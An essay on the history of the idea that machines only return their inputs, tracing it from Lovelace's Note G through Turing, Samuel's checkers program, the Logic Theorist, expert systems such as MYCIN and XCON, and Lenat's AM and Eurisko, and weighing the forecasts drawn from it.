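# How the belief that machines only reproduce their inputs has shaped AI forecasts

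## What the claim says and how forecasts are drawn from it

Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843) are a commentary on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that the English inventor Charles Babbage designed but never built. In the last of the seven notes, Note G, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". People have since made the same claim about very different kinds of machines, saying that a computer gives back only what somebody put into it. Many of them have used this claim to forecast that there are things machines will never do, or will do only in the distant future.

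### The engine and Note G

Babbage lectured on his design in Turin in 1840, and the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of it in French two years later. Lovelace translated the account and, at Babbage's suggestion, added notes longer than the translation itself. Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1842) describes an engine with two main parts. A "store" would hold numbers on columns of discs, each disc marked with the ten digits. A "mill" would take numbers from the store, add, subtract, multiply or divide them, and send back the result. Punched cards, borrowed from the Jacquard loom for patterned cloth, would control both parts, with some cards setting the operation and others selecting the columns.

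Babbage's earlier machine, the Difference Engine, could only add, and somebody had to calculate its starting numbers by hand. The Analytical Engine did not need this. A person had to know which operations to perform and in what order, but nobody had to have performed them before. Lovelace cared about this point. *An Enchantress of Number?* (2024), a reassessment of her mathematics in *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, quotes a letter of July 1843 in which she proposed the Bernoulli numbers as an example for her last note. The engine would find these numbers, a sequence of fractions that mathematicians use in infinite series, "without having been worked out by human head & hands first". People call her the first programmer because of her table of steps for that calculation.

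Lovelace opens Note G with a warning against exaggerated ideas. She wrote that people tend to overrate a new thing and then, once they realize they have done so, to underrate it. The sentence about originating comes next. She then wrote that the engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform", and that it could follow analysis (roughly, the algebra and calculus of the day) but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Its role was "making available what we are already acquainted with".

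Elsewhere in the notes she suggested that the engine might do a good deal more. In Note A she wrote that if somebody could express the relations between musical sounds in the engine's notation, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". So although people cite her for the limit, she did not conclude that a machine could never compose. In Note F she discussed the motion of the Moon, for which astronomers had published rival values of about 295 coefficients. The values for 14 of these differed in sign, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. She thought the engine would eliminate the errors of calculation, but that only building and using it would show to everybody's satisfaction whether it could follow analysis all the way.

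Later writers have widened her remark. Note G is about one engine, and its sentence about what the engine can do does not contain the word "only". Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), added "only" and applied the objection to machines in general. He also replied to a variant, that a machine can never surprise us, though Delacroix points out in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* (2021) that surprising people is different from originating something. A survey of the field, *Creativity in AI* (2024), opens with an epigraph under Lovelace's name that begins "Computers can't create anything", a sentence she did not write. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) identifies the assumption that machines just parrot back what people tell them as part of a current dispute among researchers over whether AI can interpret qualitative data.

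### Three claims under one slogan

The widened remark runs together at least three claims, which come apart once one looks at particular machines.

The *instruction claim* is that a machine does only what its programmers knew how to tell it to do. A simple traffic light changes on the schedule an engineer wrote, and it will hold up an ambulance unless the engineer thought of ambulances. The *knowledge claim* is that a machine's answers contain no knowledge beyond what people put into it. An electronic dictionary cannot define a word that its compilers left out. Both claims have roots in Note G. The *distribution claim* is that a trained system performs well only on cases like those it was trained on. A phone app that learned to name birds from photographs of European species will probably do badly in an Australian garden. This claim has no roots in Note G, because the Analytical Engine did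 not learn from examples.

A program for the Bernoulli numbers fits the instruction claim, since every step is on a card, but it contradicts the knowledge claim if it prints a value that nobody has worked out. A defender can correctly reply that the value was already "in" the formula, in the sense that it follows from it. But if what people put in includes every consequence, noticed or not, the claim rules out hardly anything in mathematics. Turing called it a fallacy to assume that a mind that receives a fact also receives all its consequences. Formal results about what can be obtained from an input mostly concern the wide sense of "in", which covers every consequence. Forecasters usually need the narrow sense, in which an answer is in the input only if somebody already had it.

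The opposite is true of the bird app. The instruction claim fails because nobody wrote down the rule that separates a chiffchaff from a willow warbler, and the programmers may be unable to tell the two apart themselves. They did write the procedure by which the app learned, but that took knowledge of how to make a program learn from photographs, not of how to identify warblers. The knowledge claim still holds, because people who knew the birds labelled every photograph and the app cannot name any species they left out.

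### Learning from examples

The labelled photographs are the app's *training data*, the examples used to set a learning system's internal numbers. Training runs a photograph through the app, compares the app's answer with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely, then repeats this with the next photograph.

People want this to produce *generalization*, which is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. They may instead get *memorization*, where the system stores particular training examples and can return them nearly word for word. A test that reuses the training photographs cannot distinguish the two, so careful testers keep some cases out of training, though these may still closely resemble the training cases. A case that differs in kind from the training data is *out-of-distribution*, a term that means little unless one specifies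 how the case differs. The Australian bird is out-of-distribution because of its species, while a robin photographed at night is out-of-distribution because of the lighting.

A well-measured example from biochemistry supports the distribution claim. Co-folding programs take the sequence of a protein and the structure of a small molecule and predict how the two fit together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) tested four of these programs on 2,600 systems and found a clear correlation between a program's accuracy and the similarity of the test case to something in its training set.

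Rankings can shift for the same reason. In *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* (2026), a program called Boltz-2 ranked first of three on a dataset that overlapped with its training data. On complexes without that overlap, all three did substantially worse, and Boltz-2 ended slightly below the other two. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), on programs that score how well a molecule binds, suggests that recent gains may partly reflect memorization. "Memorization" has a looser meaning there than in the definition above. A fall in accuracy on unfamiliar proteins is equally consistent with stored examples and with a rule that the system learned too narrowly.

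A forecast that programs for predicting how strongly molecules bind to proteins "fail on anything new" could be right or wrong depending on what the forecaster means by new. *MIRAGE* (2026) sorted its test cases both by how familiar the protein's family was and by how closely the small molecule resembled known ones. For one program, Nesso-1, the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength rose from roughly 0.1 to roughly 0.5 as the protein family became more familiar, while the molecule's similarity to known ones made no significant difference. A molecule that is entirely new to chemists can therefore be an easy case if it binds to a familiar sort of protein.

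The knowledge claim does worse in this field. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) describes earlier searches for new binding molecules that started from protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, a trained program from Google DeepMind. These searches found about as many molecules, of about the same quality, as searches that started from structures determined in the laboratory after the program's training data ended. The predictions served in place of measurements that the program had not been trained on.

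### From the claim to a forecast

None of the three claims is yet a prediction. To get one, people reason more or less like this:

1. The input limits what the machine can put out.
2. The task needs something that is not in the input.
3. So the machine will not do the task, and no machine will until somebody invents a new kind.

Menabrea's memoir contains an early example of how the argument can fail. Menabrea held that the engine must exclude "all methods of trial and guess-work" because it was "not a thinking being". The ordinary rule for long division involves guessing, since one tries a digit, sees whether it fits and corrects it. But Babbage had already found a way to divide without guessing, as Menabrea knew. Concluding that the engine could not divide would therefore be a mistake at step 2, because guessing was only part of the method people used. Lovelace disputed step 1 as well,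 writing in a translator's footnote that under certain circumstances the engine could feel about to discover which of several contingencies had occurred and then shape its course accordingly.

Step 1 can be false, as the instruction claim is for the bird app. It can also be true only in the wide sense, in which the Bernoulli numbers were already "in" the formula. The reasoning goes wrong when someone defends the wide sense and then forecasts from the narrow one.

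Step 2 involves making two lists, one of what the input contains and one of what the task requires. The first list is short for a stack of punched cards, but nobody has one for a system trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The second list often describes how people do the task instead of what the task requires, which was the mistake in the long division example.

Only step 3 introduces dates. Even if the first two steps are true of some machine, somebody may supply the missing input next year or design a different machine. The Difference Engine depended on numbers that a person had calculated first, and an observer in the early 1830s could have said, correctly, that it always would. By May 1835 Babbage was reporting six months' work on drawings for a machine that would not. Nobody built it, and general-purpose computers took another century. The observer could not have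 predicted from the Difference Engine's limit how soon the new design would come or how long working machines would take. The physicist Douglas Hartree made a related point in 1949, in a passage that Turing quotes with approval. He argued that Lovelace's remark implies only that the machines of her time did not seem able to think for themselves, and does not rule out building electronic equipment that could.

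### When a wrong forecast counts against the belief

People have made many bad predictions about computers, and this belief may not explain all of them. To fairly blame a prediction on it, we need a dated statement, the reason the forecaster gave, a known outcome, and some thought about what else could explain the mistake.

A claim yields a forecast that can be scored only if events could contradict it. Some sixty years after Turing's death, the historian Lisa Jardine wrote in *A Point of View*, a BBC column, that Lovelace's conviction that machines would only ever do what we asked of them had "not yet been proved wrong", but it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong. *An Enchantress of Number?* describes asking ChatGPT for limericks about Lovelace and receiving two new ones, but rules that the software failed the "Lovelace test" of originality because it did exactly what the instruction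 said. (According to Gajewska (2025), *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, the original test depends on whether the machine's designer can explain how it produced the work.) By the limerick standard, a machine that proved a famous conjecture on request would fail too. *An Enchantress of Number?* also guesses that ChatGPT would probably have failed if told to write a *good* limerick, which is closer to a forecast, though someone would have to judge whether the limerick was good.

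A forecast rests on the belief that machines return only their inputs if the forecaster said so, or if the prediction has no support without that belief. The reason matters because people can make the same prediction on different grounds. Turing thought that most statements of the form "a machine will never do X" came from experience with past machines. A person has seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else, and concludes that machines are like that by nature. Turing added that many of those limits came from small storage capacity. Someone who reasons from past machines may make the same forecast as a follower of Lovelace, and be just as wrong, without sharing her view. A forecaster may also have misjudged costs, hardware speed, or how long funding would last.

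Correct forecasts need the same scrutiny. Suppose someone in 1843 had argued that machines cannot originate anything, and had predicted on that basis that no machine would run Lovelace's Bernoulli program within fifty years. The prediction would have come true, but only because nobody had built an engine that could run the program.

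## Programs that search and learn, from Turing to the first game players

Douglas Hartree, a physicist at Cambridge, already believed that computers could not think for themselves when he learned that Lovelace had written something similar. In November 1946 he wrote to *The Times* to object to British newspapers calling the new machines "electronic brains". He later found Note G and quoted it in his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949) as a concise statement of his own point, that "all the thinking has to be done beforehand" by the people who design and operate the machine. Gonçalves notes in *Can machines think?* that Turing began to discuss Lovelace only after this book came out. By then Turing and Hartree had been arguing for more than two years.

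### Hartree and Turing

*The Daily Telegraph* covered the disagreement on the day *The Times* printed Hartree's letter. It had interviewed both men about the Automatic Computing Engine, which Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory near London. Hartree said the machine would always require a great deal of thought from its operator. Turing expected that one day, "possibly in 30 years", asking the machine a question would be no harder than asking a person. According to Gonçalves in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Hartree wanted fast calculation for physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing had uses in biology and cognition in mind. Hartree also warned that the fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism".

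In a February 1947 lecture, Turing granted Hartree's premise, saying that people had so far given computers only jobs they fully understood, but he saw no need to continue that way. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he thought that a machine able to alter its own instructions already had the means to do so. Gonçalves finds no mention of machine learning in Turing's papers before November 1946 and infers that Hartree's objection pushed Turing towards it. That is plausible, although the evidence is mostly the timing. In 1949 Hartree accepted that somebody might one day build equipment that learns, so the two no longer disagreed much about the machines of their day.

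Hartree and Turing discussed the question again on BBC radio in May 1951, with Max Newman, a mathematician at Manchester, speaking between them. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found that each of the three gave a different verdict on Lovelace's sentence. Hartree accepted it. He said that a program could change its own instructions as it ran, but did so "literally and blindly", and that Lovelace's words would apply even to a computer that played chess. Newman had reservations, because people could easily write programs of moderate length whose course they could not predict. He also explained that if 100,000 operations needed 100,000 instructions, somebody would have to punch them all and might as well do the sums by hand. A computer is useful, he said, because it can repeat a short list of instructions until a condition is met, so a small input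 can set off a large amount of work that nobody has done.

In his talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing agreed with Lovelace about how people used computers, and he expected this to remain their main use for many years. He argued that her sentence becomes false if we add "only" to it. A machine can do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a fault, but we can give an order without knowing its consequences, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination.

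### Turing's replies of 1950

By then Turing had published a fuller answer to Lovelace. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives several replies to her, which address more than one claim.

One of Turing's replies depends on what he called universality. Given enough storage and speed, a digital computer can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states. The Analytical Engine was such a computer, so if any machine of that kind could learn, a large and fast enough Analytical Engine could have learned too, with the right program. A forecaster who says that machines need some new principle before they can learn therefore has to explain why a new program would not be enough.

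In his best-known reply, to the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise, Turing said that machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had worked out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. This refutes none of the three claims, because a machine that follows its orders exactly, and returns nothing its programmer could not have worked out, can still surprise a careless programmer. Turing expected his critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that this is equally true when a person or a book surprises us.

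He then traced the objection to the fallacy that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences, which leads people to see no value in working the consequences out. This reply answers the knowledge claim in its narrow sense. Turing gave a good example elsewhere in the paper, while making a different point. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict its output for a number they had not tried. The example does not refute the instruction claim, since Turing had specified every step.

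Turing aimed his reply about learning at the instruction claim. He guessed that a program able to hold its own in conversation would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write it, if they discarded nothing. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", he wrote, and proposed programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. The teacher could partly use rewards and punishments, which would make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. Turing had taught a machine a few things this way, but his method was too unorthodox for him to call it a success. He also noted that if the teacher used only rewards and punishments, the amount of information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of them. The teacher would therefore need another channel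 as well, such as a symbolic language for giving orders.

Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and he therefore found it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The knowledge claim could still be true of his child machine, because the teacher might supply everything it came to know. Turing did not address the distribution claim in any of his replies. In 1950 there were no trained systems of any size whose failures on unfamiliar cases anyone could have measured.

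Delacroix argues that Turing replaced the question of whether machines can originate anything with the question of whether they can surprise us. *Can computers surprise us?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021) separates the small surprise of a sloppy calculation from the kind that makes people rethink what they believed, as when a move by the program AlphaGo led experts to reconsider the game of Go. Even that move followed the rules. On Delacroix's view, originating something means questioning and changing shared conventions while remaining intelligible to the people who hold them, which a pupil who has mastered long division has not done. This is a fair criticism of Turing's reply about surprise, but it has less force against his reply about learning, which Delacroix describes in the University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* as a rather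 different take on the objection. In 1951 Turing also offered a stricter test, saying he would credit a machine with originating something if it did something *interesting* that its programmers had not anticipated. This test still depends on what people expected, but Delacroix's standard would be hard to use in a forecast, since people would have to agree on when a machine had reinterpreted a convention.

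### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked in his spare time on programs that learned to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

The program could not simply examine every line of play. Samuel put the number of choices at about 10⁴⁰, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. Instead it looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were. It listed its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on, normally to a depth of at least three moves. It went further wherever a capture was pending, since a score taken in the middle of an exchange of pieces would mean little. At the end of each line it added up a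 score:

score = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

Each *x* measures one feature of the position, such as how freely each side can move, and each *c* is that feature's weight. The program worked backwards from these scores to the current position. It chose the move with the highest score on its own turns and assumed the opponent would choose the one with the lowest. It then played the first move of the line that came out best.

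A programmer could set the weights by hand, but Samuel had the program find them. The program had no independent measure of a good position, only the formula that he wanted to improve. Samuel noticed that the quality of the formula matters less the further ahead the program searches, so he used deeper searches to check the formula's scores. Suppose that the formula rates a position at +3, and that on the next turn a search several moves deep returns +9. The first score was probably too low, so features that counted in the program's favour in the earlier position should get more weight, and features that counted against it should get less. The program kept a running record of how often each feature's sign agreed with the sign of the difference between the two scores, and set the weights from that record.

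Samuel ran two copies of his program, Alpha and Beta, against each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, to move it away from a bad formula that small changes could not improve. Alpha also chose its own features, using 16 at a time from a list of 38 and replacing those that proved uninformative. Samuel kept one element fixed, the value of having more pieces than the opponent. Without it, the program might have settled on a useless quantity that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

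Alpha started its first series of 28 games with equal weights and played very badly. During games 15 to 21, fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the series people described it as a better-than-average player.

 The abstract's comparison with the program's author rests on judgments of this kind and not on a scored match against Samuel.

An earlier version had learned by rote, storing about 53,000 positions with their scores and looking them up when they recurred. It soon imitated master play in the opening, where positions recur, but hardly improved in the middle game, where they seldom do. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. The version that adjusted its weights played the opening badly and the middle game well. After 28 games, it still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner.

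Samuel could not have told the program how to play better than he did, so the instruction claim is false for the program's moves, though true for the learning procedure, which he wrote out in full. The knowledge claim is more accurate, because although the weights came from play, Samuel supplied every feature on the list. He had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own, and he left out some ideas that expert players seemed to use because he could not define them.

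### The Logic Theorist and the predictions of 1957

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started from the theorem and worked back towards the axioms and theorems it already had, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but do not guarantee success. According to *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), Newell knew about heuristics from the mathematician George Pólya and had taken every class Pólya taught.

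The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the one Whitehead and Russell had printed. The theorem was old and elementary, but nobody had put the shorter proof into the machine, so this contradicts the knowledge claim in its narrow sense.

In a lecture that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell announced that machines could already think, learn and create. They expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future" (quoted in the Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). They also made four predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover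 and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

### How the forecasts fared

Both predictions failed, as each event took about forty years instead of the ten that Simon and Newell expected. The best chess programs of 1968 played well below master level, as AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* notes, and IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the reigning champion until 1997. No computer had found an important new theorem by 1968 either. The first was arguably the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program called EQP proved in 1996.

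Turing's forecast for the year 2000 was more exact. In his imitation game, an interrogator questions a person and a machine by typed messages. He expected computers with a storage of about 10⁹ to play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling them apart after five minutes. No program could do this when Hugh Loebner founded a prize for chatbots in the early 1990s, according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), and none could by 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing's forecast was therefore about 25 years too early. In a 1952 radio discussion, he had predicted that it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass a harder version of the test, with no questions barred.

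Gonçalves (2024) argues in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* that Turing never meant the game as a practical test, and that the percentage was a vivid way to predict a change in how people would talk. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". But he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until then and doing the experiment, so it seems fair to judge him on the percentage. His prediction about how people would talk was no more accurate, since anyone who said in 2000 that computers think could still expect to be contradicted.

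Turing's less dramatic forecasts held up well. In 1951 he said that people would go on using computers mainly for work they had planned in advance, and they did. In 1950 he called programs that modify themselves based on their own results "possibilities of the near future", and Samuel had a learning program running by 1955.

Hartree's scepticism offers less to check, because he gave no date by which learning machines would or would not exist. He was right about the Automatic Computing Engine, which always needed a great deal of thought from its operators. He also said that Lovelace's words would still apply to a computer playing games. Within a few years this was wrong about Samuel's program, if "what we know how to order it to perform" means play that the programmer is capable of. Not every sceptic who turned out to be right relied on the belief that machines only reproduce their inputs.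 A contributor to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page remembers laughing at Simon's chess prediction, and gives knowledge of chess as the reason.

Chess players knew how fast the possibilities multiply. Gabel, in *Some studies in machine learning using the game of checkers*, gives an average of 2.8 legal moves per position in checkers and 35 in chess. Looking ten moves ahead, five for each player, therefore means about 30,000 lines of play in checkers and nearly 3 quadrillion in chess. At that rate of growth, even much faster hardware adds little depth. Samuel's computer needed 7.5 milliseconds to score a position with sixteen features, or about 130 positions a second, while Deep Blue examined about 200 million, roughly 1.5 million times as many. Since 1.5 million is about 35 to the fourth power, that speedup would let a chess program without shortcuts see only four moves further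 ahead, two for each player. Alpha–beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice, can at most double the depth.

Simon and Newell were aware of this growth. In 1958 they and Shaw published a paper on chess programs and "the problem of complexity", which they tried to address with heuristics, or rules of thumb. They mistakenly expected that heuristics that worked on elementary logic would soon work as well on chess. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how Newell came to concentrate on the "limitations and inflexibilities" of these early programs.

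Turing's errors were about how much memory and teaching a machine would need. An ordinary home computer in 2000 had around 10⁹ binary digits of working memory, so the hardware he specified was available on time, but the language models that later did well at his game take up more than a thousand times as much. He also assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, but those models learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

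Samuel's checkers program stopped improving before it could beat the best players. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a much stronger version that still could not outplay the masters. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel admitted that even players below master level had found its weaknesses and learned to steer it into positions that it handled very badly. He called its learning "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method had merit. In 1959 he had deliberately left out standard openings and other human knowledge of how to play. Twenty years later he thought that never giving the program the reasoning of expert players had been a serious omission.

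## Expert systems, which knew what experts had told them

By 1980, when Samuel regretted leaving out the reasoning of expert players, other researchers had spent about fifteen years building programs almost entirely from the reasoning of experts. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, led much of this work, and the programs became known as expert systems.

### Rules, an engine and an explanation

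An expert system has a knowledge base, which is a collection of if–then rules about one subject, and an inference engine, a general program that finds the rules that apply and links them together. Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, an exhibit text from the mid-1980s, describes the rules as very explicit statements of how human experts reason, which builders obtained by talking to them. An invented system for houseplants might have three:

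1. If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, the plant is getting too much water.
2. If the plant is getting too much water and its pot has no drainage hole, water is collecting in the pot.
3. If water is collecting in the pot, move the plant to a pot with a hole.

Some engines start from the advice they could give and work backwards. To use rule 3, the engine here has to establish that water is collecting in the pot. It can do that with rule 2, which depends partly on rule 1. No rule settles whether the leaves are yellow, the soil is wet or the pot has a hole, so the engine asks the owner. If the leaves are yellow, the soil is wet and there is no hole, it recommends a new pot. When the owner asks why, it lists the rules it used. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) thought that both experts and non-experts would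 accept a program's advice more readily if it could explain itself.

If the pot has a hole but stands inside a decorative outer pot without one, the owner truthfully answers that the pot has a hole, rule 2 does not apply, and the system recommends nothing while the roots rot. Anyone who knows what the hole is for would look underneath. The gardener who supplied rule 2 knew, but the rule contains only the gardener's conclusion. The system can also give bad advice with no sign of trouble. If the owner of a pot without a hole forgot the plant for a month and watered it five minutes ago, all three rules apply, and the system treats a lack of water as a drainage problem. A builder can add a rule for each case, but only after somebody has thought of the case.

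### MYCIN against the specialists

The best-known expert system, MYCIN, recommended drugs for serious infections. Its builders at Stanford tested it more carefully than most of their contemporaries tested their own systems. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for all ten cases from written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a computer.

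The evaluators found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5 per cent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 per cent for the student. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80, only two more than the best specialist, and Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases were few. The safer conclusion is that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists, rather than better.

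MYCIN's builders drew all its medical knowledge from specialists' experience, published cases and hospital records. It still did at least as well as some good specialists, which someone who reasoned from the knowledge claim might not have expected. Yu and colleagues suggest that its rules for meningitis covered more than most physicians know, and that the program never failed to consider a rare disease. MYCIN covered every treatable infection, while other prescribers failed to do so in seven instances. Five of these involved a case of tuberculous meningitis, for which a subtle clue was a week of headaches before admission. Nobody had told MYCIN what to prescribe for these ten patients, so its prescriptions were new in the narrow sense, although they relied on existing medical knowledge.

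### XCON and the cost of keeping it right

Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use, but a program called XCON paid for itself at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers could choose from tens of thousands of computer parts, and some ordered parts that did not work together or left out essential ones, so technical editors checked the orders. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, says that many attempts to automate this work had failed before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University tried an expert system. His team delivered XCON in 1980 with about 750 rules. Unlike the houseplant system, it worked forwards, building up the specification from the order. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings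 at $25 million a year.

DEC's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company kept releasing new parts, and someone had to add information about each one to the program. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was already writing a successor in a new language.

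Other companies followed DEC and expected their use of expert systems to grow quickly. Du Pont's head of artificial intelligence told Time that the company had 200 such systems and expected 2,000 by 1990. IBM had 50 and expected the number to double each year. Forecasters predicted a market of about four billion dollars, which was roughly ten times too high. By 1992, most of the commercial systems in a 1987 catalogue had fallen into disuse, though about a third were still thriving.

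### Knowledge as the source of power

Stefik, who built expert systems at Stanford and at Xerox's research centre PARC, describes them in *From Early Knowledge Systems to Distributed Intelligence* as a reaction against earlier work on chess and puzzles, which had relied on search and clever inference. Feigenbaum's slogan was "knowledge is power", meaning that a program would be good at medicine because it contained a lot of medical knowledge, and a fairly simple engine would be enough to use it. MYCIN's builders gave this idea some support when they removed its medical rules and kept the engine, which they called EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". When given rules about lung function, EMYCIN could interpret breathing tests.

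These builders treated the knowledge claim as a design rule. They wanted to trace every conclusion a program reached to something a specialist had said, so that a physician could check the rule behind it and correct it. Feigenbaum's principle is that a program needs a great deal of knowledge to perform well. This is a little weaker than the knowledge claim because it leaves open where the knowledge comes from, though in practice nearly all of it came from people.

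Because expert systems relied on what experts told them, people limited how fast a system could grow. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described the craft of the "knowledge engineer", who gets knowledge from specialists and puts it into a form a program can use. Specialists are busy, they disagree, and they often cannot explain how they reached a judgement they are sure of. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a textbook chapter on getting such knowledge from data instead, adds that many tasks have no human expert to interview. People called this limit the knowledge bottleneck, and labour economists later based forecasts about jobs on much the same idea.

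### Programs that seemed to discover things

A few programs of the period produced knowledge that nobody had told them. One was Meta-DENDRAL, an offshoot of Feigenbaum's first expert system, DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules apart and weighs the pieces, so an analyst needs rules about which bonds tend to break. Chemists had supplied DENDRAL's rules. Meta-DENDRAL was given the structures and spectra of known molecules, along with a rough theory of which breaks were possible. It worked out which breaks could explain each peak, then searched for general rules that covered many of the molecules. For some families of steroids, it found rules that chemists had not published. According to a profile of Feigenbaum on LittleSis, a database of influential people, this was the first scientific knowledge inferred by an AI program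 to appear in a major journal. The claim that programs knew only what experts had told them fails for those rules, because they came from measurements, though chemists still chose the molecules and the vocabulary the program could use to state rules.

AM, a program by the Stanford researcher Douglas Lenat, started with no measurements, only about 100 elementary concepts, such as the union of two sets, and some 250 heuristics for making new concepts and judging whether they were interesting. Lenat (1977) reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems in an hour. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructs how it reached the prime numbers. One heuristic detected when some but not most examples of one concept were also examples of another. AM found that some factorizations are pairs, collected these, and searched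 for the numbers that have such factorizations. It then restricted addition to primes and produced the conjecture that every even number is a sum of primes, much as Christian Goldbach had conjectured in 1742. It also arrived at numbers with unusually many divisors, which were new to Lenat, though the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

Observers were excited, but AM soon ran out of worthwhile ideas. Lenat argued in *EURISKO* that AM had benefited from the language it was written in, and he developed this explanation with John Seely Brown of Xerox in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Each concept in AM was a short Lisp program, and AM made new concepts by altering these programs slightly. A Lisp test for whether two lists are equal might compare their first elements and then apply the same test to the rest. Deleting the comparison of elements leaves a test for whether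 the lists have the same length. This small edit took AM most of the way to the idea of number. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that edits like this often produced a sensible mathematical concept. Some of AM's knowledge was therefore in the notation, where people had overlooked it.

People also supplied some of the meaning. Haase points out that AM's "numbers" were lists in which the symbol T had replaced every element. Lenat named them "Numbers".

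The computer scientist Dietterich complained in 1987 that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to establish why AM had succeeded or failed. But Lenat's next program, Eurisko, provides some evidence for the Lisp explanation. When Lenat applied the same kinds of edit to heuristics, which are not closely related to Lisp, the results were almost always useless. They improved after he designed a new language in which small changes to a heuristic usually made sense.

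Eurisko's most famous success came in a war game called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand. Eurisko then designed fleets, fought simulated battles between them, and drew general lessons from the differences between winners and losers. It started from a fleet of 20 large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be best, and ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. That fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

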